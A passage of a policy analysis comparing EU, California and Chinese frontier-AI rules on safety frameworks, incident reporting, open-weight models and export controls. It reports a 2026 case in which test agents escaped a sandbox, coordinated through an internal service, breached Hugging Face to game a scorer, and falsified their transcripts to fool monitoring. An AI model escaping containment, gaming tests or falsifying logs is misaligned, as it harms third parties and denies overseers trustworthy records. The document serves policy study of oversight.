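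The 2024 document mentions catastrophic dangers in its general provisions. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. The Interim Measures of 2023 require providers, after launch, to stop illegal output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. These duties, too, mainly concern content.

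The Governance Framework is advisory but covers more of the model's life. SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), advised developers to test regularly, write test plans and reports, and make sure commercial products can return to an earlier version. According to CCTV News, Version 3.0 asks companies to build safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and retirement, and to have emergency procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with faults.

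TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that would keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping used almost the same wording at a conference in Shanghai two months earlier, The Straits Times reported. The practical advice is most specific for agents. OhmyNews describes an appendix under which each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should cancel the agent's credentials and clear up leftover processes when the agent is retired.

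This is sound engineering, and following it would make it harder for a laboratory's model to escape. But it depends on the operator recognising a high-risk operation when the agent proposes it. TC260 itself describes the danger of models deceiving their testers, and such a model might present a risky step as routine.

Officials also admit that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the intended system would combine company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

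### Two attempts to grade the companies

Europe and California depend heavily on the safety frameworks that companies write. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by late 2025, none of them from mainland China. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, December 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each company's score on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion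 would have scored 54%.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, taken from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. Young industries also tend to score badly compared with older ones. The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in the document, so a company that tests carefully but writes little would score too low, and one that writes good commitments but ignores them would score too high. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss because it includes only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

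Some individual findings are more worrying than the totals. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. On loss of control, companies generally described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Such a framework would fit badly with the Code, which requires signatories to describe the safeguards for each tier of risk.

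The Future of Life Institute's index looks at company conduct more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. They collected evidence until 3 June and included companies that did not answer the survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

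| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Both rankings place Anthropic first, but with much to improve. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the index divides frameworks into the same four parts as the SaferAI study: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but it counts these under information sharing, not in the framework grade.

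The three Chinese companies, Z.ai (which develops the GLM models), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework by the evidence cutoff. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 came too late to count. The reviewers wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment and showed little safety leadership by the companies themselves. The regulatory environment does not explain why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- on safety frameworks while DeepSeek, under the same regulators, received an F.

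The F that all three received for risk assessment is more informative. Chinese companies that leave safety to the regulator rely on an assessment that mostly tests content, so nobody may have measured what their models can do in a laboratory or on a network. The reviewers said that deferring entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They also praised some practices, including Z.ai's incident-response arrangements and Alibaba's disclosure of how often its models misbehave.

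Mistral's F is awkward for the EU because Mistral signed the Code. The grade may partly reflect secrecy, since the Code allows the AI Office to hold a detailed framework that the public has seen little of, and the reviewers could not grade what they had not read. But unless a company publishes its framework, customers and independent researchers cannot tell whether it has one.

### Companies that set their own limits

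The main criticism of the European and Californian approach is that companies set the limits they will be judged by. METR, for example, wrote its template to meet or exceed the requirements of the Code and SB 53, but states that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt something similar and meet many of the requirements in both places.

Companies also remain free to change their minds. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions like pausing development, and often could not tell who had the final say. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. If every company measures its risks against its rivals, they can all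 lower their standards together without breaking a promise. The reviewers also want OpenAI's leadership to lose the power to overrule the company's safety advisory group.

Newer frameworks have not solved this. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision raised its security standard, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, found that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still depended on internal judgment. The institute's reviewers thought the fuller documents published as the legal deadlines approached had "weak teeth".

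The criticism applies more strongly to California than to the EU. In the EU, a company that sets a generous limit must still satisfy Article 55, so the AI Office can argue that the limit is too high. SB 53 has no equivalent duty, so California officials can object to a missing explanation, a broken promise or a lie, but not to the limit itself.

Defenders of the approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reply that nobody yet knows where the limits should be, and that legislators will learn this through disclosure. A legislature that set a biological threshold in 2023 might have chosen a quiz that every model now passes. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues defends this approach, but one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at Cal OES, and one adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which are part of the system the report describes. These moves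 don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for support elsewhere.

The critics' own research provides some support for disclosure. SaferAI could score the twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them, and legislators could use its finding that the best existing promises add up to 54%. When one company commits to outside auditors, its competitors also find it harder to claim that outside auditors are impractical. But the companies published those frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so although the study shows what disclosure can do, it doesn't show that the law has added to it.

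How much California's law adds will depend on how much detail companies disclose. The state would learn a lot about where to set limits from test scores, the methods behind them, and cases in which a safeguard failed, but nothing from a statement that a company assessed a model and found the risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. If officials accept vague summaries, the reply that disclosure helps the state decide where to set limits fails.

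The case for waiting to legislate also varies by subject. The evidence on loss of control is recent, and a number written into law today could easily be wrong. The case is weaker for corporate governance, where other industries have decades of experience. SaferAI found its widest gap in governance, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the best practices combined. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Legislators could require internal audits and executive risk officers now, without first settling what level of capability makes a model too dangerous to release.

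## When and to whom a serious incident must be reported

Companies may have to report serious incidents to the authorities, with deadlines ranging from one hour for some Chinese operators to 15 days in California. They have to report an event only if it fits the regime's definition of an incident. These definitions mostly require harm that has already happened, so a company that loses control of a model for days may not have to report it to anyone.

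### What counts as an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. Under Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
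- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Act's definition, a single death is enough, and "indirectly" covers cases in which the model was one cause among several. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, which the Act's definition doesn't name. Examples are cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters, including theft by the model itself. A company could therefore accept that its model was involved in a break-in but argue that the Act required no report because there was no serious harm to property or rights.

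SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

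Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that every category of reportable incident in California's SB 53 except deception requires actual harm. They read the catastrophe category as requiring harm above the law's thresholds for casualties and damage. On that reading, an escaped agent that does $200 million in damage is reportable in California only if it deceived its developer or injured someone. In the EU it is reportable either way, because the damage is plainly serious harm to property. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California.

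China's deadlines come from a general cybersecurity rule. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to organisations that run networks, or provide services through them, in mainland China. An incident is an event that damages a network, an information system or the data in it, and harms the state, society or the economy. Listed causes include human action, cyberattacks, software flaws, equipment faults and natural disasters. The CAC grades incidents on four levels, and operators must report all but the lowest. For example, they must report an incident that leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

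The list of causes doesn't mention an AI model's own misbehaviour, but it is open-ended, so misbehaviour probably counts when it damages a network badly enough, as a software fault would. The measures would not cover a model that deceived its testers, or one that left its sandbox without damaging anything. They require the operator of the affected network to report the incident. If one laboratory's agent broke into another company's servers, that company would have to report, and it is unsettled whether the laboratory would too.

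### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other operators |
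| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Provincial cyberspace office for most companies; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure |
| Content | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model's role, response, root cause | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use | Systems affected, time, type and level, damage, response, likely cause, leads on any attacker |
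| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Amended report, optional | Full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
| Secrecy | Officials must protect trade secrets; no general duty to publish | Exempt from the public-records law; anonymised yearly summary | Officials must protect trade secrets; no general duty to publish |

New York will be stricter than California on time. From January 2027, developers there will have 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred.

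The Code's reporting periods start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes in its analysis of the 15-day limit. This matters when a victim notices an attack long before anyone knows who carried it out. The Code also tries to keep companies from staying unaware of incidents. Signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

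California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An outside evaluator who saw a model escape could use it, but SB 53 does not protect evaluators if the developer retaliates, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That paper also finds it unclear what happens after a report arrives.

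California's 24-hour reporting rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Except in cases where a model deceives its developer, an event counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. If thieves stole a model's parameters and announced an attack for the following week, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell anyone unless the theft had already injured someone.

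### The breach of Hugging Face

The intrusion of July 2026 began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access, and their main link to the outside was Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

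According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

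On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator-level control, so they shut the service down, revoked the credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

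The agents regained internet access on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using credentials exposed online and weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

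Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate ExploitGym again. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and went public on 21 July.

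OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

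The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts (the logs of their reasoning and actions) and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they looked for ways to falsify the logs, and found a way to make one command look like another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which left out the events of May, and could redact non-public information. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They were not paid, but they used OpenAI's models for free. The investigation is still much better evidence than a company's account alone, because its central figures rest on logs and raw transcripts that OpenAI provided, and the researchers state where redactions mattered.

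### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Nobody was injured, so whether the incident must be reported in California depends on the deception category. In July, before the two reports came out, Arnold and Llerena found every element of that category uncertain. It was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every available means to solve their task.

The falsified transcripts make the case for deception much stronger. Transcripts are one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents, and a log that shows the wrong command misleads anyone who reads it, even if the agents meant to fool a scorer and not the security staff, as OpenAI could still argue.

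Sources also disagree about SB 53's exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exception covers evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

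The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and limited financial loss fell far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has since described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape", which will make it harder for the company to call the incident unremarkable. But a court could accept that description and still find that the incident did not demonstrate a risk on the scale SB 53 covers.

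The EU's rules fit the breach better, because OpenAI signed the Code and the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and whether the reporting duty covers a model that was never on the market. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which favours reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a commercial product, although the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

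China's measures did not apply because neither company's affected network was on the mainland. If the same incident involved two Chinese companies, the victim would have to report within four hours of its losses reaching the threshold. The laboratory might have the same duty for its own wrecked package service.

| Regime | Was a report due? | Latest date, counted from 20 July | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
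| EU, under the Code | Probably; testing and degree of harm unsettled | 25 July | AI Office |
| California | Unsettled; depends on deception and catastrophic risk | 4 August | Cal OES |
| New York | No, law not yet in force; same doubts as in California | 23 July, had it applied | State of New York |
| China | No; for a Chinese equivalent, the laboratory's own duty is unsettled | Four hours after discovery | Provincial cyberspace office |

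In California the date could be later than 4 August, because OpenAI may have discovered the falsified transcripts only during the investigation. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", but it does not specify whether a company has discovered an incident before it knows the facts that make it reportable.

The EU's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI made the breach public four days before the Code's deadline, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it also filed a report in California, because such reports are exempt from the public-records law.

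OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was also far more detailed than California would have required. SB 53 requires only a date, a reason, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, which a company could provide in a paragraph. OpenAI published a chronology that includes warnings it had missed, though not until 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement.

### The Medicare portal

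OpenAI was much slower to inform the authorities about a second incident, which involved access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government in September, at least two months later, which is several times the longest deadline in any of the three regimes.

That gap alone does not prove a breach of the rules, because the deadlines run from discovery or awareness. If OpenAI learned of the access in late August, a September notice could have been prompt. If it knew in June, the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have passed by early July at the latest. The access would still have to count as serious, and the Act's fundamental rights category is unlikely to cover it, because that category concerns obligations under EU law and the patients were in Australia.

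In California, an agent's access to a poorly protected portal could be reportable only if it led to an injury or a catastrophe, or if the agent deceived its developer. The sensitivity of the records would not make it reportable. If the portal were in China, China's measures would place the duty to report on its operator.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to notify the organisation whose system its model entered. Foreign governments also depend on someone passing the information on. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

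### Near misses

Other industries learn a lot from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report unintentional violations.

SB 53 covers near misses only through the deception category. The Code mentions them only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident that has already happened. California's nearest substitute for near-miss reporting is the regular summary of risks from internal use that large developers send to Cal OES. A company could describe an escape there, but it only has to summarise assessments it has made. The law also requires Cal OES to restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and its provision on sharing covers incident and whistleblower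 reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

OpenAI may not have had to report what its agents did before the Hugging Face breach. By 5 July it knew that agents under test had seized administrator control of an internal service, and it had evidence from 27 June that they were using the service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. No outsider had been harmed, so a report was due only if the agents' behaviour met California's deception test.

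If a law had made the events of 5 July reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. The Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the break-in began, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the attack. Only a deadline close to New York's would have been short enough to help.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, so a short notice from them might have described only a server failure. To learn more, an official would have needed the expertise to ask why a test had caused the failure and the authority to get an answer.

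Near-miss reports would show how often such incidents happen, which no government now knows, even if the reports prevented nothing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count covers only what METR could find. KQED reports that, among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others does not mean they had none.

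### Proposals for sorting and extending reports

In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more serious. They write that California will still need to ensure that enough information about these incidents reaches the government. Officials will also have to settle how to decide which reports need attention first.

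Arnold and Llerena make more specific proposals. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Companies would report other events if the government could learn something new about risk from them, for instance because an event was unexpected, revealed advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary.

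The proposal would sort reports mainly by urgency. A few severe incidents would need a rapid response, while most events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could wait for a later or periodic report. If writing a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a simple notice first. Companies could combine and anonymise reports of minor events, and the agency could refine the categories and investigate when a report gives too little detail.

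This would work reasonably well for the events of spring 2026. The notes that agents left in Artifactory in May belong in a periodic report, where an official might have seen a pattern across several training runs. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July is harder to classify. It had affected nobody outside the company, which might justify a slower deadline, but the attack began six days later. A sensible rule would require quick notice whenever a model gains administrator access that its developer did not intend, and leave most other sandbox failures to the periodic reports.

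After the breach, OpenAI published a post in August calling on California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, but that the protections might be necessary. His objection applies less to reporting than to round-the-clock monitoring, because reporting costs little once a company has noticed an incident.

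Companies may also look less carefully for problems if they must report everything they find to the state. The METR and Redwood investigators faced a similar problem. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgment about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to report would remove some of that pressure, because access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. Arnold and Llerena add that the law must set a minimum standard for risk assessments, or companies could avoid reports by testing less.

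China may require broader reporting. Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the state planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that the government was speeding up AI legislation and that developers and operators should actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. Disclosing risks and vulnerabilities would cover many near misses. He did not give a deadline or say who should receive the reports. China and the United States have agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents, but it connects governments and places no duty on companies.

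California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires Cal OES to send the legislature its first annual summary of incidents on 1 January 2027. The summary must be anonymised, which will be difficult with so few frontier developers, and it can include only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. If it includes none from 2026, the legislature's official record of the law's first year will omit the breach of Hugging Face.

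## How the rules treat open-weight models

Incident reports, monitoring and corrective orders depend on a developer being able to see and control its model after release. A company that publishes a model's parameters can do neither for copies on other people's servers.

Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one graphics chip and less than $200. People who do this do not have to tell anyone, so regulators may not know who they are, and the EU's one-third rule for modified models does not cover them.

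Safeguards built in before release last longer. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But it could still use dangerous information a user pasted into a prompt, and presumably information it found with a search tool. Most of the useful safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release, and some dangers remain even then.

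### The EU: lighter duties until a model has systemic risk

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the models, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The duties on copyright and training-data summaries still apply.

For a model to qualify as open-source under the EU AI Act, its provider must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or require very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama is open-weight but not open-source under the Act.

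The relief does not cover models with systemic risk. This now matters for Chinese developers because their largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. A developer that offers such a model for download in the EU must meet all the duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

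The Code of Practice takes into account how a model is released. Signatories must choose safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, including further training meant to remove them. A company that releases its model's weights would struggle to show that it meets this requirement if its only safeguard were the model's refusal of dangerous requests. It could instead filter the training data, as in the 2025 experiment, or keep the weights private.

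The Code's suggestions for monitoring a model after release include bug bounties and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A provider can do all of this for an open model, but it cannot analyse usage logs that only others hold. If the Commission ordered a recall, the provider could take down its own files, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, and warn the customers it knows about, but copies on private machines would keep working.

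Timing therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Under the Code, the full safety report may arrive up to 15 business days after release. If officials then find a serious gap in the report, they can still have access to a hosted model restricted, but thousands of people may already have the files of an open-weight one. Recital 112 of the Act acknowledges this problem and calls early notification especially important for models that providers plan to release as open source.

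### California: no exemption, but little to enforce after release

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the parameters counts as deployment and changes the developer's duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | Continues, but safeguards that depend on controlling access stop working |
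| Publish a transparency report | The developer has to do this by the release date |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Continues |
| Protect unreleased parameters from theft | Ends for this model |
| Report critical safety incidents | Continues, but the developer may never hear of them |
| Protect whistleblowers | Continues |

The incident categories fit open models poorly. Theft of parameters is irrelevant when anyone can download them, and it is hard to say when a developer "loses control" of a model it deliberately released. The duty to report a catastrophe that has already happened still makes sense, if someone traces the harm to the model. Even the vetoed SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer controlled.

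SB 53 also covers few open models in practice. According to estimates in ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers are prominent publishers of open weights, so many of the most capable open models are currently below that threshold.

### China: official support for openness

Chinese officials promote open models as a matter of policy, presenting open release as a way to build a domestic software ecosystem and share AI with developing countries. But TC260's Governance Framework lists weaknesses of both open and closed models. It notes that open models' safeguards can be removed, and that users cannot adjust a closed model's safety rules, which often misjudge the context. It also lists the risk that attackers could tamper with a model's parameters directly or plant back doors in them.

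China's binding domestic rules mostly concern services offered to the public, and a company that only posts weights online offers no such service. In a 2024 technical document, TC260 told providers that build on another company's model to use one that its developer has already filed with the authorities. This gives developers of open models a commercial reason to file.

### Announcement No. 48 and its three tests

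On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Catalogue is based on foreign trade law and is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains.

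One entry covers the core technology of frontier models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

The controlled technology includes the parameters, important checkpoints (saved states from training), source code, architecture, and techniques for improving training and making models run faster. A company could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner, even if it does not share the finished model.

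The parameter test currently matters more than the compute test. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often use mixture-of-experts designs, which need little training compute for their size. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly 12 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The parameter test covers the model regardless of its training compute. A developer could avoid this test by keeping a model slightly under 2 trillion parameters.

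The ranking test is much vaguer. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any. A top-ten place in overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency could be enough, so a developer might need a licence because its model was among the safest in the world. A cheap, popular model could also qualify through usage alone, then stop qualifying once customers moved elsewhere.

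Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses DeepInfer to show how far this could reach. DeepInfer is open-source software that helps AI models run more efficiently, and DeepSeek released it four days after the announcement. It supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which then ranked first by usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. If officials accept that ranking, DeepInfer could count as controlled technology for making a leading model run faster, even though it is not a model.

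### Prohibited and restricted technologies

If the ministries adopt the draft, companies will be banned from exporting prohibited technologies and will need a licence to export restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries.

The prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set performance benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville reads the benchmarks as also covering sandbox escape and self-replication, which are close to the loss-of-control risks in the Governance Framework. The ministries would also ban the export of high-performance agents for those sensitive settings and of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data.

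Frontier models are restricted but not prohibited. The same is true of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers need, and of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. A model is exempt from the important-data entry if the data is lawfully public, or if the data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training set and the model meets further safety conditions. An exempt model can still fall under the frontier entry.

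None of the AI entries that Akin lists covers help with biological or chemical weapons. The ministries propose to ban exports of techniques for enhancing pathogens, but they classify these as biomedical technology. An open model that explained those techniques well would not appear to meet any AI entry on that ground alone.

### Registration and automatic licences

One part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any listed technology or completing exports already under way. The duty lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect. It covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for foreign use, and changes that put a Chinese technology owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

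Registration gives the ministry information about who sends what abroad before it finalises the list, but it is not an export licence. The form covers the recipient, the end use and, according to ChinaTalk, exports made without a contract. Publishing weights for anyone to download would fit that last description.

The draft offers automatic licences for restricted AI technology in several cases, including open-source release. The Commerce Ministry said companies would essentially be able to export as soon as they reported. The draft would also exclude technology already in the public domain, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, which would be a modest delay for a model release, but the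 licence requirement would also give officials a way to hold a release back.

The first known registrations came within a week. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but the post described registration. MiniMax said that its registration covered some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state-media account identified no model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations. These cases show that developers can complete the process, but not what officials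 check.

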